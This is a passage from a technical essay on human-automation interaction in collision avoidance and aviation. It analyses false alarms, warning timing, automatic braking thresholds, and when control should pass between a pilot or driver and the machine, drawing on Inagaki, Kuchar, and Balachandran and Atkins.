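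Not every experiment finds a cry-wolf effect. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and colleagues, described by Kaß, drivers ignored 98% of false alarms when a quarter of alarms were false, but only 61% when three quarters were false. Frequent false alarms seem to have made them more cautious. A designer should therefore measure r with the alarm's actual pattern of errors, after drivers have had time to get used to it.

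### When a more sensitive detector prevents fewer accidents

If false alarms lower r, making a detector more sensitive can do more harm than good. Suppose a machine must judge 100 hard stops that drivers fail to react to and 10,000 safe situations. Its d′ is 4, and the designer can choose among four thresholds. Let r be 0.2 plus 0.74 times the share of alarms that are true. The 0.74 is Schuler's estimate for acting without checking, and the 0.2 is an assumption.

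| Hard stops detected | False alarms | Alarms that are true | r | Accidents a warning prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.1 | 2 | 97% | 0.916 | 63 |
| 84.1 | 13 | 86% | 0.838 | 70 |
| 93.3 | 62 | 60% | 0.644 | 60 |
| 97.7 | 228 | 30% | 0.422 | 41 |

The most sensitive setting detects nearly all the hard stops but prevents the fewest accidents, because drivers ignore most of its alarms. If r had stayed at 0.7, that setting would have prevented the most accidents, 68. Automatic braking does not depend on r, so at the same setting it would prevent about 98 accidents, though with 228 false stops. The best threshold for a warning therefore differs from the best threshold for automatic braking, even with the same sensors.

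The example assumes that drivers who don't respond at once don't respond at all, but some will check and then brake. In Schuler's estimates, about 0.52 of the 0.74 fall could be people switching from immediate action to checking. This is only a rough comparison, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments. If everyone who checked still braked in time, r would fall by only 0.22 as the share of true alarms fell from one to zero. Starting from 0.94 again, the four settings would prevent 64, 77, 80 and 77 accidents. The third setting is now the best, and the most sensitive one is nearly as good. The cry-wolf effect therefore does the most harm when drivers have no time to check.

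The formula for r probably underestimates how often drivers respond to warnings. In the two road studies, only 27% and 19% of alarms were clearly useful, so the formula predicts response rates of 40% and 34%. Drivers braked after about 80% of the useful alarms. Some would have braked without the alarm, but many probably looked at the road and saw that the alarm was right.

### Whether automatic braking makes drivers less attentive

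Drivers may instead depend on the machine too much. If automatic braking leads them to look away more often, (U, NA) becomes more common and some of the braking's benefit disappears.

In the braking example, drivers fail to react to 10 hard stops in a million moments. Automatic braking leaves about 0.6 accidents and a warning leaves 3.4. Assuming that the warning did not affect attention, drivers would have to miss about 57 hard stops before automatic braking left as many accidents as the warning. If the machine detects only 70% of the stops that drivers miss, as in the earlier example of correlated failures, a rise to about 17 is enough. Neither figure includes collisions caused by false stops.

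Inagaki distinguishes overtrust from overreliance. Overtrust is mistakenly judging a system to be trustworthy, and overreliance is mistakenly deciding to depend on it because of that judgment. A driver who wrongly believes that the brakes will prevent any collision but still watches the road overtrusts the brakes without overrelying on them.

Drivers use adaptive cruise control every day, so they have many chances to form an opinion of it. It lets them relax or attend to navigation, and they can usually take over if it does something unexpected. Emergency brakes rarely operate, so drivers have little experience to base trust on. When the brakes do operate, it is for only a few seconds, which is too short for a driver to do anything else or to correct a failure. Inagaki therefore doubts that even drivers who overtrusted the brakes would risk their lives by relying on them.

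This reply leaves out the time before the emergency. A driver who believes the car will catch any mistake can look at a phone more often throughout the journey, and gains something each time. In Meyer's terms, this is reliance on silence. Schuler found that the more likely silence was to be correct, the more often people trusted it without checking. On the road, silence is nearly always correct because danger is rare. In the braking example, a machine that misses 5% of hard stops is wrong in about 1 in 20,000 of the moments it classes as safe, so drivers would have little chance to learn about its misses from experience.

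Overreliance can also be unintentional. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias, the tendency to make errors by following an imperfect aid, affects both experts and novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A warning in the owner's manual is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent overreliance.

The driving evidence gives Inagaki some support. Lees and Lee paid half of their drivers to search for phrases on the touch screen whenever they felt comfortable. Drivers with a collision alarm did not complete significantly more searches than drivers without one, or start the next search significantly sooner. But each group had only about eight drivers doing searches, so the experiment could have missed a substantial change. The drive lasted 27 minutes, and the cars gave warnings but did not brake automatically. To test the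 worry about automatic braking directly, researchers would need to record how often drivers look away over months of driving, with and without the system.

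## Setting the moment to warn and the moment to act

A driver needs enough time to respond to a warning, but the earlier the machine warns, the weaker its evidence. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones, 2007) gives the example of a car on a bend that points for a fraction of a second at an object beside the road. A simple detector that extends the car's path in a straight line will predict a collision, even though the car is already turning away. Earlier predictions are also less reliable because sensors measure distant objects less accurately and other road users have more time to change course.

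Automatic braking can wait for better evidence because it does not depend on the driver's reaction time.

### The last moments to warn, brake and steer

Jones works through the case of a car travelling at 60 mph (97 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. The car can slow down at 0.8 g, or 7.85 metres per second every second, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking after a warning. The distance needed to stop in time is:

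speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first part is 40 metres and the second is 46, so the warning must sound at least 86 metres away. Automatic braking needs only the 46 metres. A driver could also steer round the vehicle, which takes 1.1 seconds if the car has to move 10 feet sideways at 0.5 g. Jones suggests a distracted or sceptical driver might take three or even six seconds to react.

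| Latest moment for | Distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, if the driver reacts in 6 seconds | 207 m | 7.7 s |
| Warning, if the driver reacts in 3 seconds | 126 m | 4.7 s |
| Warning, if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds | 86 m | 3.2 s |
| Automatic braking | 46 m | 1.7 s |
| Starting to steer round the vehicle | 30 m | 1.1 s |

Time to collision is the time left before impact if the car keeps its present speed. Stopping takes 3.4 seconds, and at one point Jones treats that as the shortest time to collision at which braking can still prevent a crash. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed, so the correct limit is 1.7 seconds.

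If the driver and the machine brake equally hard, automatic braking can start later than the warning by exactly the driver's reaction time, whatever the speed. Many drivers brake less hard than the machine would, which widens the difference. A driver who brakes at 0.4 g needs the warning 132 metres away, or 4.9 seconds before the collision. The time brakes take to build up pressure narrows the difference, because a delay of 0.2 seconds would require the machine to start braking about 5 metres earlier.

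The limits also change with speed. At 30 mph, automatic braking can wait until 0.85 seconds before the collision, half the lead time it needs at 60 mph. A threshold fixed in seconds will therefore be too early at low speeds or too late at high ones.

In the braking scene, the car ahead is moving when it starts to brake. If both cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, the following car must start braking within its headway, the time it takes to cover the gap. With a headway of 2 seconds and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, the machine has half a second to detect the hard stop and sound the alarm. With a headway of 1 second, no alarm can come early enough for that driver, but automatic braking can still prevent the collision.

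### Kuchar's curve

These calculations use a single reaction time, but drivers' reaction times vary, and some drivers would look up without a warning. James Kuchar, an aerospace engineer, developed a method that allows for both in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems* (1995). *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) defines the method's terms, calling an alert unsuccessful if an accident follows it and unnecessary if no accident would have happened without it.

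For each possible threshold, the designer predicts what will happen with an alert and what will happen without one:

P(successful alert) = 1 − P(accident | alert)

P(unnecessary alert) = 1 − P(accident | no alert)

The system operating characteristic curve plots the probability that an alert would succeed, on the vertical axis, against the probability that it would be unnecessary, on the horizontal axis. Suppose a car is heading for a collision. While it is far away, an alert would almost certainly succeed but would probably be unnecessary, so the curve starts at the top right. It moves left as the driver has fewer chances to avoid the collision unaided, and it ends at the bottom left, when nothing can prevent the collision. The best place for an alert is the top left corner, where it is certain both to be needed and to work.

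The height of a point above the diagonal is the amount by which the alert reduces the risk of an accident:

P(successful alert) − P(unnecessary alert) = P(accident | no alert) − P(accident | alert)

On the diagonal, an alert causes as many accidents as it prevents. Below the diagonal, it causes more than it prevents, perhaps by startling drivers into swerving.

Dividing the height above the diagonal by 1 − P(unnecessary alert) gives the response probability, r, as in the earlier formula for driving records.

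Suppose, for illustration, that a car is travelling at 60 mph, the stopped vehicle ahead is real, and there is no room to steer round it. Suppose also that reaction times to a warning follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and that in each second, half of the drivers who have not yet braked look up and brake without help.

| Time to collision | P(unnecessary) | r | P(successful), warning | P(successful), automatic braking |
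|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4.0 s | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3.5 s | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 3.0 s | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2.5 s | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 1.7 s | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

A warning at 3.2 seconds is just early enough for a driver with the average reaction time, so it would help only half of the drivers who need it. To help 95% of them, the car has to warn at 4 seconds, but then four in five warnings go to drivers who would have braked in time anyway. Automatic braking can wait until 1.7 seconds, when a driver who has not yet braked can no longer stop in time. The curve for automatic braking runs along the top of the graph to the ideal corner, while the curve for warnings stays far from that corner.

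*Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) found that, in a simplified example of rear-end collisions, uncertainty about human response time was the main limit on performance, while the expected sensor errors made little difference. With the numbers above, reducing the standard deviation of response time from 0.5 seconds to 0.25 would let the warning wait until 3.7 seconds instead of 4.2 and still help 98% of the drivers who need it.

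Tests of real warning algorithms suggest that the compromise between warning early and limiting needless alerts can work poorly. NHTSA evaluated several algorithms using recordings of everyday driving, and they appeared to alert drivers unacceptably often. If drivers had braked at 0.5 g in response to the algorithm that alerted least often, only about 20% to 25% of them would have avoided collisions like those tested.

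### Two meanings of "unnecessary"

Inagaki and Sheridan call support unnecessary when the driver is already doing what the situation requires. Kuchar's definition depends instead on what would have happened without the alert. The two definitions can therefore classify the same alarm differently.

| Situation when the alarm sounds | Inagaki and Sheridan | Kuchar |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is already braking hard enough | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
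| The driver is looking away but would have looked up in time | Correct | Unnecessary |
| The driver is braking, but too gently to avoid a crash | Unnecessary, if any braking counts as acting | Necessary |
| There is no danger and the driver is not braking | Inappropriate | Unnecessary |

The second row makes the largest difference in practice. If the car in the example warns 100 drivers at 4 seconds, all 100 warnings are correct support by Inagaki and Sheridan's definition, but about 80 are unnecessary alerts by Kuchar's. Those 80 drivers would not have crashed even without the warning, so Kuchar's definition is the better guide to how many accidents a system prevents.

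It is harder to apply, though, because nobody can observe what a driver would have done if the alarm had stayed silent, as Winder and Kuchar (2000) point out in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*. A camera can record whether the driver was braking when the alarm sounded, but designers have to estimate the rest with a model of how people behave without alerts, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model.

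Winder and Kuchar also distinguish improper alerts, which the operator believes to be wrong. A driver may consider an alarm improper if they have seen the stopped vehicle and are about to brake, or if they think the alarm came too late.

### Deciding how long to wait

Winder and Kuchar compare three rules for when to issue alerts about aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. The Precision Runway Monitor alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft enters, or will soon enter, a forbidden strip between the two approach paths. A NASA system issues some alerts only if it predicts that two aircraft will nearly collide. A third system, developed at MIT, repeatedly calculates the risk of a collision if the threatened aircraft were to turn away and climb now. It delays the alert until that risk reaches 0.001.

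The MIT rule fixes the probability of a successful alert at 0.999, with no limit on unnecessary alerts. In the driving example, a warning timed by this rule would sound about 4.4 seconds before the collision, when 85% of alerts would be unnecessary. If most alerts had to be necessary, the warning could not sound until less than 2.7 seconds before the collision, which is too late for most drivers.

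Waiting is most valuable when the evidence is about to improve. Winder and Kuchar (2004) describe an aircraft approaching a mountain. It may or may not be set to climb over the mountain, and its path will soon show which. If the crew will still have time to climb safely after that, alerting them earlier gains nothing and may be unnecessary.

Winder and Kuchar decide when to alert using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an action's value depends partly on the choices it leaves open. This takes into account the option of alerting a moment later, which simpler methods often overlook because they compare alerting now only with never alerting. Lefèvre, Bajcsy and Laugier apply a similar idea to cars in *Probabilistic Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*. Their strategy sometimes postpones the decision to intervene in order to collect more information.

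The earlier illustrative losses, 100 units for a false stop and 20,000 for an accident, show how the comparison works. Suppose that waiting half a second would clear up 95% of false detections but make 20% of real collisions unavoidable. If p is the probability that the danger is real, waiting is better than braking at once when:

p × 0.2 × 20,000 < (1 − p) × 0.95 × 100

Waiting is better if p, the probability that a trigger is correct, is below about 2.3%. In the braking example, the average trigger has a 0.9% chance of being correct, so the car should wait. If waiting never made a collision unavoidable, it would be better at any p below one.

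### Braking while the driver could still steer away

At 60 mph, a driver can still steer around a stopped vehicle for about 0.6 seconds after it is too late to brake. A car that brakes automatically 1.7 seconds before the projected impact will therefore sometimes interrupt a driver who was about to change lanes.

Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson (2002), in *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a Volvo prototype that brakes only when neither braking nor steering can prevent the collision. They considered it more important to avoid faulty interventions than to prevent every collision, partly because the law required that the system itself cause no hazards.

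This caution does little harm at low speeds, where a car can stop in less distance than it needs to steer away. The two distances are equal at around 50 km/h for an obstacle 2 metres wide, according to Jansson and colleagues, and at about 63 km/h using Jones's figures. At higher speeds, braking starts too late to avoid the collision and can only make it less severe. Using Jones's figures, a car travelling at 97 km/h just stops in time if it brakes 1.7 seconds from collision, but hits the stopped vehicle at 57 km/h if it waits until 1.1 seconds.

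In tests against an inflatable car at 30 to 70 km/h, the Volvo prototype reduced the speed by 10 to 17 km/h. Its brakes were weaker than those in Jones's example, and its sensors stopped detecting the target at close range. When the team drove it in ordinary traffic with the brakes disconnected, it still made some faulty decisions to brake, mainly at low speeds with many objects nearby. These seemed to come from sensing errors, including false targets, which can trigger braking even when the system waits until a collision appears unavoidable.

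Later methods brake earlier if the driver is likely to accept it. *A Probabilistic Framework for Decision-Making in Collision Avoidance Systems* (2012) considers both how necessary an intervention is and how likely the driver is to accept it. It assumes that drivers will accept braking when they are likely to judge the situation critical, given what they can see and predict.

In *Probabilistic Threat Assessment and Driver Modeling in Collision Avoidance Systems*, Sandblom and Brännström give the example of a child who enters the road while playing. The driver cannot easily predict where the child will go, so the car can brake early without much risk of annoying the driver. A driver about to overtake a slow lorry knows how they will pass it and would probably be annoyed by the same early braking.

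Distraction is another reason to brake earlier. Brännström, in *Decision-Making in Automotive Collision Avoidance Systems*, found that a system could intervene earlier for drivers it judged to be distracted without significantly increasing the risk of unnecessary interventions. This is because distracted drivers are less likely to brake in time themselves. By Kuchar's method, if only one in ten of them looked up and braked in each second, instead of half, an intervention at 3 seconds would be unnecessary 13% of the time instead of 59%.

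The car can also brake earlier when the driver has no room to steer, for example because of a barrier on one side and a lorry on the other. Braking at 1.7 seconds then doesn't interrupt a swerve that could have avoided the collision. To use this rule, the machine has to monitor the neighbouring lanes as well as the road ahead. Some systems can also steer by themselves, and *Decision-making on when to brake and when to steer*, by Brännström, Coelingh and Sjöberg, describes how to choose between braking and steering. The choice depends on how far the vehicles are offset sideways in rear-end conflicts, and on their speeds when their paths cross.

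Thresholds can also be based on comfort instead of physical limits. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) notes that drivers may find an intervention a nuisance if they could still have avoided the collision comfortably. If 0.4 g is the hardest braking that drivers find comfortable, a driver at 60 mph can still stop comfortably until 3.4 seconds before the collision. Between 3.4 and 1.7 seconds, stopping in time requires harder braking, and fewer drivers are likely to object if the car starts it.

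### Warning first, then braking

A car can also warn early and then brake if the driver does nothing, as some pre-crash systems do.

Let D be the probability that the machine correctly detects the danger and the driver's inaction, and let a be the chance that late action still works. This includes the chance that a second check confirms the danger. If a share r of drivers respond to the warning, the brakes get a second chance with the remaining 1 − r:

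P(accident prevented) = D × [r + (1 − r) × a]

In the braking example, D is 0.941 and r is 0.7. If a is 0.8, the staged design prevents 0.941 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.884 of the accidents. That is much closer to immediate automatic braking (0.941) than to a warning alone (0.658).

The greater benefit is fewer false stops. If 5% of false detections persist until the second check, about 49 of the 989 false detections per million moments lead to braking, and the other 940 lead only to a warning.

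| Per million moments | Warning only | Warning, then braking | Immediate braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 10 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| False warnings | 989 | 989 | 0 |
| False stops | 0 | 49 | 989 |
| Total loss | 57,400 | 17,200 | 98,900 |

The last row uses the earlier losses, with 1 unit for a false warning, and again includes only accidents that follow a trigger. The staged design also has a lower loss than a design that brakes on strong evidence and warns on weak evidence, which loses about 23,300 units.

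Under the break-even rule, adding late braking to a warning multiplies the break-even ratio by s / a, where s is the share of false detections that persist. Here s / a is 0.05 / 0.8, so the ratio falls from 351 to about 22, and late braking is worth adding if an accident costs more than about 22 times as much as a false stop. Replacing the staged design with immediate braking would prevent another 0.56 accidents but cause 940 more false stops, or about 1,670 for each additional accident prevented.

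The staged design also depends less on the driver. If r falls from 0.7 to 0.4, a warning alone prevents 37.6% of the accidents, but the staged design still prevents 82.8%. If every driver learned to ignore the warning and wait for the brakes, the staged design would prevent 75.2%.

Because the brakes provide a backup, the first warning can be early and mild. Jones proposes an unobtrusive signal that a collision is possible, followed by a more urgent alarm if the danger grows. The first signal may lead the driver to look up or slow slightly, and so react faster to the alarm, without calling for an emergency response.

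In *Novel Interfaces That Enhance a Driver's Ability to Perceive Forward Collision Risks*, Matsuoka, Nojiri and colleagues tested a similar idea at Honda with 17 people in a driving simulator. A conventional warning appeared 1.8 seconds before a collision. In some drives, a light, sound, seat belt or seat vibration also began to signal the risk up to about 4 seconds ahead and grew stronger or more frequent as the risk rose. When the car in front braked while drivers were busy with a touch screen, they braked 0.67 to 1.33 seconds sooner on average with the early signals. Each person drove this scene 25 times, so they probably expected the car ahead to brake, and the benefit might differ on a real road. In a second scene, which encouraged drivers to follow too closely but involved less danger, no signal had both a good effect on safety and good acceptance from drivers.

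### When staging fails

A staged design fails if it has to warn the driver first even when there is no time to respond. If an object appears 10 metres in front of the car, or an engine fails late in a takeoff run, the warning uses up time needed for braking. The machine should brake at the last moment when braking can still help, even if the warning has only just sounded.

Late braking also adds little if it rarely prevents the accident. When a is 0.2, the staged design prevents 71.5% of accidents, not much more than the 65.8% for a warning alone. The value of a may be this low at high speeds if the system waits until the driver can no longer steer away, although braking will still reduce the force of many collisions.

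The formula needs the value of a for drivers who did not respond, which may be lower than the average. Suppose half of all dangers develop slowly, with r and a both at 0.95, and half develop suddenly, with r at 0.45 and a at 0.65. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.8, but most of the drivers who fail to respond face sudden dangers, where late braking works less well. The staged design then prevents 84.9% of the accidents instead of 88.4%.

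A second check removes few false stops if it repeats the first check's error. Half a second is enough to show that a car on a bend is turning away from a tree, but a misaligned radar will keep detecting the same false obstacle until the truck has passed it. If every false detection persisted, the staged design would produce as many false stops as immediate braking, add 989 false warnings, and prevent fewer accidents. A designer should therefore measure s separately for each cause of false detections and, where possible, use a different sensor for the second check.

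A driver may also respond to the warning by braking too gently to stop in time. The second check therefore has to compare the driver's braking with the braking needed to stop, and repeat the comparison until the danger has passed.

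## Moving authority between person and machine as time runs out

A car that warns first and brakes later takes authority from the driver partway through an emergency. How soon a machine must take over depends on how much time the danger leaves. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) compares how much time different warnings leave. An airliner's collision avoidance system issues its instructions 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the most urgent ground proximity warnings sound 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before the crash.

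An engine failure during takeoff can leave the crew plenty of time to respond or none, depending on how fast the aircraft is moving when the alert sounds. Inagaki used this case to show that whether the crew or the machine should have authority can change within a single takeoff run. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) had already modelled the control of large, complex systems, allowing for operators who distrust warnings or misread the situation, and for how fast the process changes. Inagaki concluded that always keeping the human in control is unwise.

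### Stopping or continuing a takeoff

Every airliner takeoff has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. US regulations, quoted by Code7700 (2019), define V1 as both the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop and still halt within the distance available, and the lowest speed at which the aircraft can safely continue the takeoff after an engine fails. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop, but if it fails at or above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

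Pilots have only a second or two to apply the rule. In that time, they must notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. As Code7700 points out, they must have decided by the time they reach V1, though many think they have two seconds after that. Suppose an aircraft gains 4 knots every second and the pilot needs two seconds to respond. If the alert sounds less than 8 knots below V1, the pilot will begin stopping too late, even though the engine failed before V1.

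Crews seldom abort a takeoff, and they usually stop safely when they do. AIN (2015) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration review of about 430 million takeoffs from 1958 to 2003. Crews aborted 143,000 of them, or one in 3,000, and 97 of those ended in a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft. According to statistics that Inagaki cites, crews began to stop above V1 in 58% of overruns. Continuing the takeoff, or stopping with the correct technique, could have prevented 80% of the accidents.

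### Inagaki's takeoff model

Between 1997 and 2000, Inagaki developed a probability model to find out whether a machine should make this decision. The model starts when an engine failure alert sounds, and it allows for errors by both the sensor and the pilot:

- The alert may be false.
- The pilot needs time to respond.
- The pilot may believe a false alert, disbelieve a true one, or be unable to tell which it is.
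- A wrong or late decision has a cost, which depends on the situation.

A pilot who cannot tell whether the alert is true can assume that the engine has failed (the trustful policy) or that it is working (the distrustful policy). Inagaki compared the expected loss under each policy with the expected loss if an automated system decides.

| When the alert sounds | Who can still stop in time | Who should decide |
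|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and machine | Pilot |
| Close to V1 | The machine, and perhaps the pilot | Depends on the situation |
| Just below V1 | Only the machine | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Neither | Machine, which continues the takeoff |

Far below V1, the pilot's slower response does little harm, and the pilot may recognise a false alert that an automated system would act on. Just below V1, the pilot should continue whether or not the alert is true, and the danger is that they will try to stop. Suppose 100 pilots receive an alert at this point, and 70 believe it, 10 think it is false and 20 cannot tell. If one in ten of those who treat the engine as failed does not realise that it is too late to stop, 9 pilots abort when the policy is to trust the alert if unsure, and 7 when the policy is to distrust it. An automated system that always continues at this point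 would avoid all of these aborts.

Between these two extremes, the answer depends on how often alerts are true and what each error costs. Take an alert that sounds just below V1, when only the machine can stop in time. Suppose that after a real failure, an automatic stop costs 2 units on average and the pilot's late response costs 6. After a false alert, the automatic stop again costs 2, but the pilot's response costs only 1, because some pilots realise that nothing is wrong. If p is the probability that the alert is true, the machine should decide when:

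p × (6 − 2) > (1 − p) × (2 − 1)

This holds when p is above 20%. If pilots recognised every false alert and continued at no cost, the threshold would rise to 33%.

Inagaki concluded that airlines should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. In every phase, the distrustful policy had a lower expected loss than the trustful one, which supports the "go-minded" habit of continuing when in doubt. Far below V1, a pilot who continues can still stop a moment later if the engine has in fact failed.

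In the last phase, Inagaki gives the machine authority only to continue the takeoff, arguing that no pilot would accept a machine that aborted while the pilot was trying to take off. But forcing a takeoff could also be disastrous if, for example, birds had damaged both engines. The aircraft might be unable to fly, and running off the end of the runway at reduced speed could be the better outcome. The model covers the failure of one engine, and only 21% of the 97 serious accidents and incidents that AIN describes involved engine failure. Fires, burst tyres and bird strikes can produce similar symptoms, so an automated system would first have to distinguish them from an engine failure.

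### Naming the fault or naming the action

An alert that names the action to take might let the pilot keep authority. "Engine failure" means "stop" below V1 and "continue" above it, so the pilot has to interpret the message when there is least time. In Inagaki's model, a pilot who receives a "Go" message almost at V1 does as well as the machine.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested this idea experimentally in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" after an engine failure was more effective than one that showed an "Engine Failure" caution. However, people's decisions were less accurate with the better message alone than when authority could pass to the machine. One reason, according to the model, is that a pilot who sees "Abort" just below V1 needs time to respond and may act too late to stop.

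"Abort" can also become wrong within a second, as the aircraft passes V1. Inagaki and colleagues call this property time-fragility. They argue that it may affect people's trust in the automation and their self-confidence, since a pilot who sees "Abort" change to "Go" may think the machine has made a mistake. They proposed a display that shows how quickly the advice will expire.

### Trading authority in a simulated plant

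Inagaki, Itoh and the psychologist Neville Moray also studied the trading of authority in a simulated heating plant. Thirty students controlled the temperature of an apartment block and dealt with faults in the pipes. They had to send a repair crew for a leak and shut the plant down for a complete break. The computer identified the faults, but its messages were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. Each student worked in one mode where the computer only gave warnings and suggestions, and in another where it could also send the repair crew or shut down the plant without a command.

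The students had far more accidents when the computer could not act. But the results also favoured keeping people in control to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. People lost less water than the automation when faults were small, especially if the warnings were reliable, while the automation did better with severe faults. So whether the person or the automation should have authority depended on the severity of the fault, much as it depends on speed during a takeoff.

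After this experiment, Inagaki and colleagues proposed adding level 6.5 to the ten-level scale of automation. At this level, the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it, and the operator cannot veto the action. The announcement is meant to keep the action from surprising the operator.

People may not welcome a machine that can take control from them. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, analysed how much people trusted such automation. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when the person disagreed with a correct action. When people could not intervene, they continued to trust perfectly reliable automation but tended to lose trust if it was highly but not completely reliable. Real machines are never perfectly reliable, so operators need to be able to see why the machine acted.

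### Watching the whole takeoff

Inagaki's model starts with an alert and covers one decision. In *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, Balachandran and Atkins describe a system that instead monitors the whole takeoff, takes control when necessary and then gives it back. At each step, the system either leaves control where it is or switches it between the pilot and an automatic safety controller.

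A Markov decision process needs a list of possible states. In this one, each state combines seven features:

- Speed and distance along the runway (16 regions)
- Nose angle and height (8)
- Sideways position and heading (25)
- Throttle at idle or maximum (2)
- All engines working, one failed or all failed (3)
- Whether the pilot has selected manual or automatic control (2)
- Whether the pilot or the safety controller is actually in control (2)

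Multiplying these gives 76,800 states. The regions for speed and distance matter most for the decision to stop or continue. In some, the aircraft can stop safely; in some, it can take off safely even if an engine fails; in some, it can do both; and in the most dangerous region, it can do neither.

Balachandran and Atkins estimated the probability of moving from each state to every other by simulating many takeoffs, both with the pilot in control and with the safety controller. They then set penalties for running off the end or side of the runway, for striking the tail on the ground, and for overriding a pilot who wants to be in control. The model also allows a smaller penalty for keeping control after the pilot has asked for it back. The best action in a state s is the one that gives the largest value in:

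V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is zero or negative here because it consists of penalties. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, between zero and one, reduces the weight of later penalties. A computer solves the equation for every state in advance and stores the results in a table, so during the takeoff the system only has to look up the action.

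In one version, the penalty weights are 100 for an overrun and 0.4 for overriding the pilot, and the discount factor γ is 0.7. If the overrun penalty is counted only once, an overrun one step away has a discounted penalty of 70. Compared with never intervening, an override is then worthwhile if it reduces the probability of an overrun by more than about 0.6 percentage points. For an overrun ten steps away, the discounted penalty is only 2.8, so the override must reduce the probability by more than about 14 points. The machine therefore leaves the pilot in control while the danger is distant and intervenes on weaker evidence as time runs out.

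The resulting policy does not intervene while the aircraft is in a safe region with enough margin. When the aircraft enters the region where an overrun is imminent, the safety controller takes over, reduces thrust to idle and stops the aircraft.

Balachandran and Atkins tested the policy in a simulation of a real incident. In March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 in Melbourne entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes into the flight computer instead of 362.9, so the engines produced too little thrust. The aircraft ran past the end of the runway and struck its tail before climbing away. In the simulation, the safety controller takes over when the aircraft is too slow for its position on the runway and stops it well before the end.

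Inagaki thought no pilot would accept this kind of intervention, because the machine aborts while the crew is trying to take off. But the Emirates crew did not know that they had entered the wrong weight. Pilots might object less to an override when the machine has detected something they could not easily see, especially if it also shows them why it intervened.

The policy is sensitive to the penalties. In another version, the safety controller lowered the nose to prevent a tail strike but immediately returned control to the pilot, while a strike was still possible. Balachandran and Atkins could correct this by increasing the tail-strike penalty. They also developed a version that limits the probability of entering a dangerous state. When they set the limit for tail strikes to zero, the controller kept control until the risk had passed.

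Balachandran and Atkins's results are weaker evidence for overriding pilots than they might seem. The researchers deliberately made dangerous states more likely under the simulated pilot than under the safety controller. They also assumed that the sensors worked and that the system always knew the true state, whereas Inagaki's model starts with an alert that may be false. A designer would need to combine the two approaches, because a system with a faulty airspeed sensor could abort a safe takeoff.

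### When an automated car asks its driver to take over

Machines also hand authority back to people, sometimes with little notice. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 at 35,000 feet, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls sometimes over-corrected, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. Inagaki and Sheridan cite the accident as evidence that even professionals find such a handover difficult.

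Ordinary drivers face a similar handover in cars with conditional driving automation, which is level 3 on the driving automation scale published by SAE, an engineering standards body. This scale is separate from the ten-level scale. The car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else. When the car is about to leave those conditions or detects a fault, it signals the driver to take over. Under the 2016 version of the standard, the automation then switches off after a suitable interval, on the assumption that the driver will be ready.

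Inagaki and Sheridan criticised this assumption in 2018. A driver may not notice the request, may not understand the situation, or may not know what to do. If the automation switches off anyway, nobody is controlling the car. They used the ten-level scale to compare four designs:

- **Standard request.** The driver has T seconds to take over, and then the automation switches off.
- **Confirmed handover (level 5).** The automation switches off only after it detects that the driver has taken over. If the driver does not respond, the car tries to reach a safer state, for example by stopping at the roadside.
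- **Request with a veto (level 6).** The driver can refuse, and the car then tries to reach a safer state. If the driver neither takes over nor refuses, the automation switches off.
- **Short-notice request (level 6.5).** The automation announces that it is about to switch off, and does so almost immediately.

*6－2 RTI のメッセージデザインの期待効用* ("The expected utility of takeover-request message designs"; Inagaki, 2018) gives a formula for the expected utility of each design. Let a be the benefit when the driver takes over successfully, b the benefit when the car reaches a safer state by itself, and c the loss when nobody is controlling the car. The benefit of a takeover at very short notice is a′, which is less than a because the driver is likely to drive badly at first.

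- Standard: a × P(takes over) − c × P(no response)
- Confirmed: a × P(takes over) + b × P(no response)
- Veto: a × P(takes over) + b × P(refuses) − c × P(no response)
- Short notice: a′ × P(takes over) − c × P(no response)

For illustration, let a = 1, b = 0.8, a′ = 0.7 and c = 50. Suppose 90% of drivers take over when given T seconds, but only 60% do so at short notice. Suppose also that when drivers have a veto, 6% refuse and 4% do not respond.

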